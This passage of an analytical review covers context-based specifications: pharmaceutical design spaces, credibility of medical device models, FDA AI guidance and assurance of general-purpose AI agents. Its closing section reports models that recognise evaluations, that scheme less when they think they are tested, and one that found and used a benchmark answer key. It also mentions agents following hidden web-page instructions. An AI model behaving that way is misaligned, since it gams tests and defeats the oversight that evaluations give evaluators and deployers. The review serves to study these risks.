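| Notification, low risk | The same, usually with less supporting information | Type IA |
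| Not reported | Records the change internally, where inspectors can check it | None |

The list of established conditions depends on how well the manufacturer understands the process. For powder blending, ICH compares minimal, enhanced and performance-based approaches. In the performance-based approach, an instrument measures the blend during mixing. That measurement becomes an established condition, and the manufacturer can justify leaving some of the mixer's settings off the list. The requirement then applies to the result, which is what patients depend on, but an undetected fault in the instrument matters far more.

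Q12 also lets a manufacturer agree in advance how it will test and report a future change, much as predetermined change control plans do for AI devices.

### When the average batch passes

Q8 does not specify how much assurance a design space must provide. John Peterson, a statistician at GlaxoSmithKline, raised this problem in 2008 and explained it for a wider audience in Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010). Engineers commonly fit an equation for the average value of each quality attribute and accept the settings at which every average meets its limit. But individual batches vary around these averages, so this region is too large and includes settings with a low chance of producing a batch that meets every limit.

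In the tablet example, if the 80% boundary marks average dissolution and batches vary symmetrically around that average, half the batches made on the boundary will fail. If the variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average must be at least 80 + 1.645 × 2, or about 83.3%, for 95% of batches to pass. The design space should then end at the 83.3% contour, assuming the fitted equation is exactly right.

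More attributes make the problem worse. The next table assumes four independent, normally distributed attributes, each with the same margin between its average and its limit.

| Margin, in standard deviations | Batches that meet one limit | Batches that meet all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | 84% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 91% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Attributes of the same batch are seldom independent. With a margin of one standard deviation, the share of batches that meet all four limits could range from 37% to 84%, depending on how the attributes vary together. Separate limits for each attribute don't determine this share, so the calculation has to treat the attributes jointly.

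Peterson's own example comes from early research on making a drug's active ingredient. The chemists varied temperature, pressure, the amount of catalyst and the reaction time. A batch had to meet four limits:

- less than 0.15% of an isomer of the starting material (a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement);
- less than 2% of an isomer of the product;
- less than 3.5% of a particular impurity;
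- a purity above 95%.

Even at the best settings, the probability of meeting all four requirements was only about 60–70%, so three or four batches in ten would be expected to fail. A later analysis of the same data indicated that a larger experiment and a 30% cut in process variation would together raise that probability to at least 95%.

### The Bayesian remedy

Peterson's remedy is to define the design space by the probability that a future batch passes. In the notation of Claycamp (2013), in *Statistical Methods for Establishing the Design Space and Control Within Design Space*, it is the set of settings *x* for which

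P(*Y* ∈ *A* | *x*, data) ≥ *R*,

where *Y* contains all the quality attributes of the next batch, *A* is the set of acceptable values and *R* is the required reliability. This is almost the general form of a context-based specification, with 1 − *R* as the permitted rate of failure. To calculate the probability at one setting, a computer:

1. starts from a probability distribution for the unknown coefficients of the equations, based on the experiments and any earlier knowledge;
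2. draws one set of coefficients from that distribution;
3. adds random variation between batches and, where relevant, in raw materials or humidity;
4. calculates all the quality attributes and checks them against their limits;
5. repeats this thousands of times and reports the share of simulated batches that pass.

The second step allows for the possibility that the experiments gave the wrong equation, so the result combines permitted variation in the process with uncertainty about the equation. A probability of 65% may describe an erratic process that chemists understand well or a steady one they have hardly studied. The erratic process needs better control, while the little-studied one needs more experiments, so the manufacturer should report the two sources of doubt separately as well as the total.

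A tolerance interval states a share of batches and a level of confidence separately. *A Method for Finding a Design Space as Linear Combinations* (2023) uses these intervals instead of predicted averages to set ranges for biological drugs. Its method can handle more than ten process parameters, and in the paper's tests it found larger regions than methods that divide the parameter space into a grid. It outputs simple ranges, which suit operators better than a set of probabilities.

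The parametric bootstrap is a simpler alternative to Bayesian statistics. The computer generates artificial results from the fitted equation, fits a new equation to them, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times to estimate how much the coefficients could differ. Peterson warns that the basic version tends to make the design space slightly too large. He also warns that any of these calculations can be too optimistic if an unmeasured variable changes or if extreme batches are more common than the model assumes. Running more simulations will not reveal a cause that the model omits.

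The conventional region is sometimes only slightly wrong. Gregg Claycamp, an FDA risk analyst who stressed that he was not presenting agency policy, applied a Bayesian method to a product's dissolution measurements from seven time points. The method removed only a small part of the range of one of the four process parameters. However, the conventional map would not have shown that the chance of passing at all seven points was about 74%. Measurements at neighbouring points had correlations of 0.91 or higher, so multiplying seven separate probabilities would have been misleading.

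Manufacturers usually test the finished product, so a failed batch does not necessarily reach patients. But Q8 allows a manufacturer with enough knowledge of its process to replace some of those tests with measurements during production. The reliability of the design space matters more when the manufacturer does less testing at the end.

### Adoption by industry and regulators

ICH and its member regulators have accepted the design space in principle, but most companies do not claim one. *Implementation of Quality by Design (QbD) Principles in Regulatory Dossiers* (ter Horst, Turimella and colleagues, 2021) searched the public assessment reports of 494 medicines that the EU approved from 2014 to 2019. Of the 271 with full applications, 104 (38%) used "quality by design", the systematic approach that includes the design space, and the share did not grow. Among those 104, the share claiming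 a design space rose from 6% in 2016 to 35% in 2018. Public reports may omit details of an application, so these figures could be too low.

Over longer periods, few submissions include a design space. *Design Space and Control Strategy* cites averages of 8% of European submissions between 2009 and 2023 and 2% of Japanese ones between 2009 and 2018. *Implementation of Established Conditions and Use of Quality by Design Principles* reports that more than 70% of new drugs approved in Japan since 2021 used quality by design, but the survey counted any product whose review report contained a term such as "control strategy", which requires far less than a design space.

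Cost is probably the main obstacle. The experiments are expensive and come when companies are hurrying to market. A manufacturer that expects to run its process at one setting for years also gains little from permission to change that setting. ter Horst and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which more than half of the respondents from industry did not agree that quality by design brought a better return on investment. Companies also complained that regulators treated quality by design inconsistently.

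Peterson's version has spread as an analytical technique, but regulators do not require it. Q8 sets no minimum probability, and *Working within the Design Space* notes that the exact form of the region seems to be left to the applicant. Some developers choose a strict limit themselves. For example, *Development of a Robust Control Strategy for Fixed-Dose Combination Bilayer Tablets* ran 10,000 simulations for a two-layer diabetes tablet and set the acceptable limit at 1%.

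Easier software has removed one obstacle. In 2010, Peterson complained that ordinary statistics packages could not produce the joint predictions he needed. JMP's *Design Space Profiler* (2025) describes a standard tool that simulates thousands of points evenly across a region and reports the share that meets all the limits. That share is an average, so a region that scores 99% could still contain a corner where most batches fail. Peterson's criterion avoids this problem because it applies to every setting separately. Regulators could reasonably ask for the lowest probability anywhere in the proposed region, which would also make applications easier to compare.

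### The context of use of a computer model

Device makers use computer models to predict, for example, whether an implant will crack or how a pump will affect blood. In this field, "context of use" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere: in V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), it means the role and scope of a model in answering a particular question. Using a model to choose between two early designs is therefore a different context from using it to replace a laboratory test, even if the calculation is identical.

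The standard has six main steps:

1. State the question of interest, which is the decision about the device.
2. Define the context of use: what the model will predict, and what other evidence will inform the decision.
3. Assess the model's risk. This combines model influence, the weight of the model relative to the other evidence, with decision consequence, the harm that could follow from a wrong decision.
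4. Set credibility goals, which state how thorough each kind of evidence must be for that level of risk.
5. Gather the evidence.
6. Judge whether the model is credible enough for this use. If it isn't, improve the model, collect more evidence or reduce the model's role.

The evidence falls into three groups. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements. Applicability is how closely the validation resembles the intended use. For example, a model that accurately predicts blood flow at 3 litres a minute may be wrong at 6. The standard divides these groups into 13 factors and suggests grades of rigour for them, of which these are typical.

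| Factor | Less rigorous | More rigorous |
|---|---|---|
| Devices tested for comparison | One | Enough for statistical conclusions |
| Test conditions | A single condition | The whole range expected in use |
| Comparison with measurements | By eye | Calculated differences, with the uncertainty of both model and measurements |

*Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, 2019) applies the standard to a generic centrifugal blood pump. Engineers need to know whether the pump destroys too many red blood cells. They use a flow model to predict the forces on the cells, estimate the damage from those forces, and compare the results with laboratory measurements. The paper considers two contexts of use for the same model. In one, the pump keeps blood moving during heart surgery, and in the other, it supports a patient whose heart is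 failing.

A surgical pump runs for hours, while an assist device may support a failing heart for days or longer. If the model underestimates the damage, the patient on the assist device is exposed to it for much longer and may be too ill to tolerate it. The decision consequence is therefore greater, so a comparison that is good enough for the surgical pump may be too weak as evidence for the assist device, even though the model's equations are the same.

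The FDA built on this framework in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, its final guidance of November 2023. The guidance accepts a broader range of evidence, including results from patients and from earlier studies not designed to validate the model. It covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not purely statistical ones such as stand-alone machine learning.

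Neither document converts a level of risk into a maximum error. The developer proposes the goals and the reviewer decides whether they are high enough, so they should agree on them before the results arrive. A developer can lower model influence by adding a laboratory test, but this is justified only if the test would reveal the model's errors. For example, a bench test at one easy flow rate would not reduce the influence of a model that predicts damage at all other flow rates.

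### AI evidence about drugs

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, proposes a similar procedure for AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as office tasks that don't affect patients or the reliability of a study. Its seven steps again start with the question, the context of use and the model's risk. The sponsor then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

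The FDA took comments until April 2025. The guidance was still a draft in January 2026, when the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, one of which calls for a clear context of use. Even final FDA guidance does not bind sponsors, but a sponsor who ignores it has to convince reviewers in some other way.

Two hypothetical cases in the draft show the effect of model influence. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after each dose. The sponsor wants to use an AI model to identify participants at low enough risk to go home. The model's output would be the only basis for that decision, and a mistake could be fatal, so both influence and consequence are high. In the second, an AI system inspects the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong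 volume could also harm patients, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each batch before release, which lowers the model's influence and therefore its risk.

For the first model, overall accuracy would be a poor acceptance criterion. If 2% of participants would have the reaction, a model that labelled everyone low-risk would be 98% accurate but miss everyone who would have it. The criterion should instead limit the share of these participants whom the model labels low-risk. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at most 5%, the sponsor would need 59 participants who had the reaction, all correctly identified. At a rate of 2%, finding 59 would take about 2,950 trial participants.

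Few early trials are that large. If a sponsor has too little evidence, the draft allows it to add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce safeguards or change the model. The sponsor in this case could keep everyone in hospital and use the model only to choose who gets closer monitoring. Anyone whose reaction the model missed could then be treated there, and each trial would add to the evidence needed to send people home.

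## General-purpose models and AI agents

Unlike a sponsor that uses AI to provide evidence about a drug, the developer of a general-purpose language model can't name the decision the model will inform, because customers use the same model to draft contracts, answer patients' questions and write software. Acceptable performance is even harder to specify for AI agents built on these models, because they act through tools, for example by sending emails or changing records, and choose many of the steps themselves.

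### A separate assessment for each use

Khlaaf wrote *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) for the security company Trail of Bits, and it appeared as a preprint in 2026. She argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model as a whole, because without a defined operational envelope it has too many applications, each with its own risks. Aviation authorities approve particular designs against particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Khlaaf wants AI developers and auditors to likewise assess the risk of each intended use separately. Even a hazard common to several uses needs its own assessment in each, because its sources and consequences differ. For example, an invented fact in a short story does little harm, but one in advice about a drug dose could kill someone.

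To describe a use, she extends the operational design domain (ODD) from driving to AI in general and divides it into five categories. The last column of the table below applies them to an imagined chatbot that answers questions about vaccines.

| Category | What it covers | Vaccine chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the task | Public health information |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, builds, supervises or supplies data for the system, and everyone it affects | Parents, and the nurse who reviews difficult answers |
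| Vector | The parts and interfaces through which harm can arise or spread | Outdated training data, the chat window |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability and language | Pregnancy, poor English |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data and money | Users' messages about their health |

The assessor considers every category, including those that seem to carry no risk, and rates each hazard by its severity and probability. Khlaaf leaves estimating the probabilities to other research. Her categories therefore help assessors find hazards, but assessors need further evidence to show that a use is safe enough.

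Khlaaf also distinguishes a system that does what people intend from one that is safe. AI researchers often speak of value alignment, which means designing a system whose goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf regards this as a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. A safety requirement limits the harm the system may cause in doing so. In her driving example, the system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². A car could meet the first requirement and still violate the second. Human values include not injuring bystanders, so alignment and safety overlap more than her definitions suggest. But she is right that a system designed to match human values still needs a hazard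 analysis.

The comparison with aviation also allows for dividing assessment between developers and deployers, a conclusion Khlaaf does not draw. Authorities certify engines separately from the aeroplanes that carry them. A model's developer could similarly test for hazards that recur in most uses, such as instructions for making weapons, and leave each deployer to assess the rest. Deployers would still depend on a model they did not build and often can't inspect. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) warns that general-purpose AI can be too complex for established assurance methods, which are limited to specific contexts, even as it is being used in clinical assistants and automated driving.

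### From a broad rule to a coverage figure

The *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, published in September 2026, explains how to write and test a specification for one use. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. The example draws on a real US outbreak of 72 cases in 2019.

| Part of the method | Measles example |
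|---|---|
| Operating environment: who uses the system and in what conditions | The general public during an outbreak, with diagnosis and other diseases out of scope |
| Operational envelope: the behaviour declared acceptable there | All the requirements and their criteria |
| Requirement: a broad rule | Do not increase the risk of transmission |
| Acceptance criterion: a statement that an expert can check against one response | If the user's vaccination status is unknown, ask about it |
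| Probe: a test question | Is public transport safe, and what precautions should I take? |
| Attestation: an expert's recorded judgement | Fail, because the chatbot called public transport generally safe and never asked about vaccination |

The expert also records whether the criterion was appropriate and whether the evidence was sufficient. One bad answer is enough to show a failure. Software derives the test situations from an existing ontology of infectious disease with more than 800 classes and discards impossible situations, such as a person who is immune to measles without ever having had the disease or a vaccine.

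Experts give each criterion *a* a weight *w*(*a*) according to the harm that a bad answer could do. Coverage is then

*C* = Σ *w*(*a*) over tested criteria / Σ *w*(*a*) over all criteria.

Suppose the criterion on vaccination status has a weight of 3, and two others have a weight of 1 each: declining questions about other diseases, and explaining how measles spreads when someone asks about public transport. If an evaluator tests only the first, coverage is 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60%, whether the chatbot passes or fails. The method separately reports the shares of tested criteria that the chatbot passed, that it failed and that the experts could not decide.

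The weights prevent an evaluator from easily raising coverage with trivial tests, but they don't apply to the results. A chatbot that fails on vaccination status and passes the other two criteria has a pass rate of 67%, although the failed criterion carries 60% of the weight. Readers therefore need to see the names of the failed criteria, which are available from the method's records.

Coverage also depends on what the developer declares. Deleting the two untested criteria from the envelope would raise coverage from 60% to 100% without any new tests, so the method permits comparisons only between evaluations that share an envelope. A criterion counts as covered after one judged response, even if the judgement is "cannot be determined". An evaluator with 300 probes might use 200 on vaccination status and 50 on each of the others. If the chatbot passed them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure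 rate would be 1.5% for the first criterion and 5.8% for the others, yet all three would count equally as covered. Those bounds hold for questions that the software generates at random, and worried residents may ask different ones.

In the hypothetical evaluation, coverage is 62%. The chatbot passes 71% of the tested criteria and fails 22%, with 7% undecided, and the evaluators declare it unfit for use. These figures illustrate how to report a result and are not evidence that the method finds more faults than ordinary testing.

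### Specifications for agents

Specifications for agents have to cover actions as well as answers. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines a formal envelope for agents in regulated businesses. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard description of each agent a financial firm deploys. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines which test criteria still work for agents that help commanders plan and direct operations.

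| Proposal | What the specification fixes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tuan and Sanyal | Permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations, degree of autonomy | Experiments on generating test scenarios |
| Hsu and colleagues | Degree of autonomy, ODD, permitted and prohibited actions, controls | A working draft with no pilot yet |
| Richard and colleagues | A limited role, with rules on sequences of actions | A review of 240 testing practices and a dozen interviews, but no tests of agents |

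In Tuan and Sanyal's example, an agent that looks for money laundering is allowed to flag a transaction, file a report or escalate a case, but not to approve a loan. It must never tell customers that the bank has reported them. Software derives test scenarios, including cases just above and below numerical thresholds, from an ontology of the industry's rules. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios may go into service. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and the system blocks any agent that scores lower.

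The pass marks, which Tuan and Sanyal call illustrative, conflict with the envelope. A rule against ever warning a suspect permits no failures, but an agent could fail every test of that rule and still go into service if those tests made up no more than 5% of the total. Each safety rule needs its own limit. An anecdote in the paper supports this. During a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent processed 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a rule for converting names dropped the Vietnamese accents.

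The experiments compared ways of writing the tests, but did not compare agents that had been through certification with agents that had not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 60 sets of 30 scenarios for five combinations of industry and country, using four kinds of background information. In a separate step, the same model judged how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios covered and how many of 25 planted faults they should reveal.

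| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Faults the scenarios should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry only | 41% | 59% |
| A set of invented users | 33% | 57% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 64% |
| The full ontology | 48% | 55% |

The only statistically reliable difference was the gap in coverage between the ontology and the invented users. The gap appeared again, at 11 and 14 percentage points, when two other models wrote the scenarios. The differences in fault detection could be due to chance. The ontology-based scenarios caught 40% of the faults when run against faulty agents, or 51% and 56% when the other two models wrote them. Based on these results, a bank that already gives the model the relevant regulations as plain text has little reason to build an ontology.

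Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that would require 95% coverage of the regulations, about twice what their best method achieved. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark. They acknowledge that a model may favour its own scenarios when judging them, and that one author designed both the ontology and the checklist that measured coverage. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. The study is still the only one of the three to offer experimental results, and it reports the unfavourable ones.

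Hsu and colleagues write each profile as a claim that a test could disprove. For example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but may not merge them into the product or deploy them. A person approves every merge. The claim expires after one month, or sooner if someone significantly changes the model, tools or controls. The draft sorts actions into 12 classes, from reading data to creating further agents, largely by how hard they are to undo. Failing a critical condition blocks the profile, however good the average performance is.

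The profile has three levels of assurance: the firm's own statement, tests by the firm, and tests by an independent assessor. Its overall level is the lowest that it earns on any of its four parts, so a profile with thoroughly tested controls but an untested claim about autonomy gets the lowest level. Under the draft, assessors also check how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, to detect employees who approve everything an agent suggests. If employees approve proposals automatically, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings imply. It is not yet known whether two firms would describe the same agent in the same way, and the first planned pilot would test this.

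Military command is a harder case because an opponent will try to create conditions that nobody listed. Richard and colleagues note that a car maker can state road types, weather and speeds in advance, but that battlefield conditions are hard to describe this way. Similar-looking actions can also have very different consequences. In one of their scenarios, an agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit, and the other, an hour before an attack, moves the unit that protects the main force. A tester who groups both as "unit reassignments" and samples only one could miss the dangerous one.

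Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions behind existing tests that are less reliable for agents. One is that evidence stays valid until someone changes the software. An agent that carries its own conclusions from one watch to the next can behave differently even though its version number is the same. They conclude that broad claims about such a system lack support, but that narrower ones may be possible as methods mature. A tester could show that an agent is fit for one delimited role, judge the whole sequence of its actions instead of the final answer, measure how much it varies between runs, and have software check dangerous actions against formal rules before they take effect. Their reasoning is careful, but they infer most of the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, not from measurements.

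### Whether deployers can set the bounds

Khlaaf, Tuan and Sanyal, and Hsu and colleagues think the organisation deploying a general-purpose system can set limits on each use. Their best argument is that a deployer can limit what an agent does without predicting everything people will say to it. An agent with no access to payments can't send money, however cleverly someone words the request. Permission can also depend on context. Bensalem and colleagues would put institutional rules inside the ODD, so that a hospital robot that can cross a crowded corridor would still have to stay out of it during hours when the hospital forbids entry.

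The opposing argument is that contexts of use change faster than anyone can list them. Users phrase requests in many different ways, and an agent may read a web page containing hidden instructions and follow them. An agent may also gain new tools after it has been approved. Hsu and colleagues describe a platform at the payments company Stripe that connects to more than a thousand skills and tools, on which teams continually create and alter their own agents. A model update can also change behaviour in every context at once.

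Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, argues that nobody can complete an agent's specification at design time. A request such as "prepare for a business trip" is incomplete until the agent adds the company's travel policy and the traveller's preferences. Park would give each agent a job description that limits its authority, complete the specification when the agent is used, and check the result afterwards. The paper illustrates the idea with two conceptual case studies but doesn't test a working agent. The approach suits ordinary office tasks, but testers can check only the limits in the job description beforehand, because the rest of the specification doesn't exist yet.

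Park and Richard and colleagues also want firm limits on what an agent may do, so the two sides are fairly close. How far those limits help depends on the kind of harm. If the harm requires a particular action, such as moving money or deleting records, the deployer can withhold the tool or have software check each use of it. For platforms, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate profile, enforced in software, that sets upper limits for every agent built there. Withholding tools doesn't help when the words themselves cause the harm, as with bad medical advice. The deployer then has to rely on criteria like those for the measles chatbot, which cover only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. An agent with permission to email customers falls between these cases, because software can restrict the recipients much more easily than the content.

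The method suits an agent with a few tools and reversible actions much better than a general adviser. In either case, a deployer that declares a narrow use must keep people within it. The EU AI Act ties a provider's duties to the intended purpose, but stating a purpose does little to limit actual use if customers routinely ask for something else. Records of requests outside the declared use would show whether people are staying within it.

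### When models recognise tests

The hardest objection is that models can often tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. The term need not imply consciousness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model did best. Developers have since released newer models, which are probably even better at this.

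This experiment measured what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, roughly 9% of the records from one alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, included the model mentioning that it might be in a test. In separate research, Anthropic examined models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues infer that models recognise tests much more often than they mention it. That is plausible, but the 9% and the 26% come from different tests,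 so the gap between them does not measure how often models recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased its covert misbehaviour and inserting such reasoning reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) cites further work in which models that mentioned tests often behaved more safely. It adds that what a model learned about tests in training may make it behave more safely in them even when it doesn't mention them. Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead misbehave in a simulation because nothing there has real consequences. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.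 *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that detecting a test and acting differently because of it can vary partly independently, so a high score from Li and colleagues does not by itself invalidate a model's test results.

A context-based specification treats tests and real use as separate contexts, but every laboratory result may come from tests. If so, by the theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues, more tests of the same kind can't reveal a difference in real use. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below the limit of 10%, but recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, so the rate in real use is 25%. They also prove that an average over test-like and realistic conditions can't reveal this gap, because a model that behaves well only in tests can have the same average as one that behaves the same way in both.

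The usual sample-size calculations also become unreliable when a model recognises some of its tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. A run of 299 tests without a failure would normally support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. This model would pass all 299 about 55% of the time, because only about 60 of the tests could expose the problem. The evaluator would need 1,497 tests to regain 95% confidence, and if the model recognised every test, no number would be enough.

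A model that finds a way to do something dangerous in a test can evidently do it, whether or not it recognised the test. But even a test of ability can mislead. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred that it was taking a web research benchmark called BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it. Its score no longer measured the research skill the benchmark was designed to test. Test recognition most weakens claims that a harmful behaviour is rare, because they assume that the rate in tests matches the rate in real use.

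More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compared its simulated tasks with records of its own staff using a coding agent. This lets researchers separate clues that come from the artificial setting, which they can remove, from clues that come from the task itself. The institute accepts that clues from the task may be unavoidable, because many of the gravest risks arise in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. Being given such a task is therefore good evidence of a test.

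Evaluators can also vary the clues and measure how much the behaviour changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that does this and produces a narrower claim instead of a score, but so far they have only applied its reasoning to three past incidents. Until such audits have a track record, a deployer should treat a low failure rate in tests as provisional and start with uses where an undetected failure would be easy to reverse. The deployer can then expand use as records from each context accumulate. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, protection has to come from limits that hold however the model behaves, such as withholding the tool that would cause the harm.
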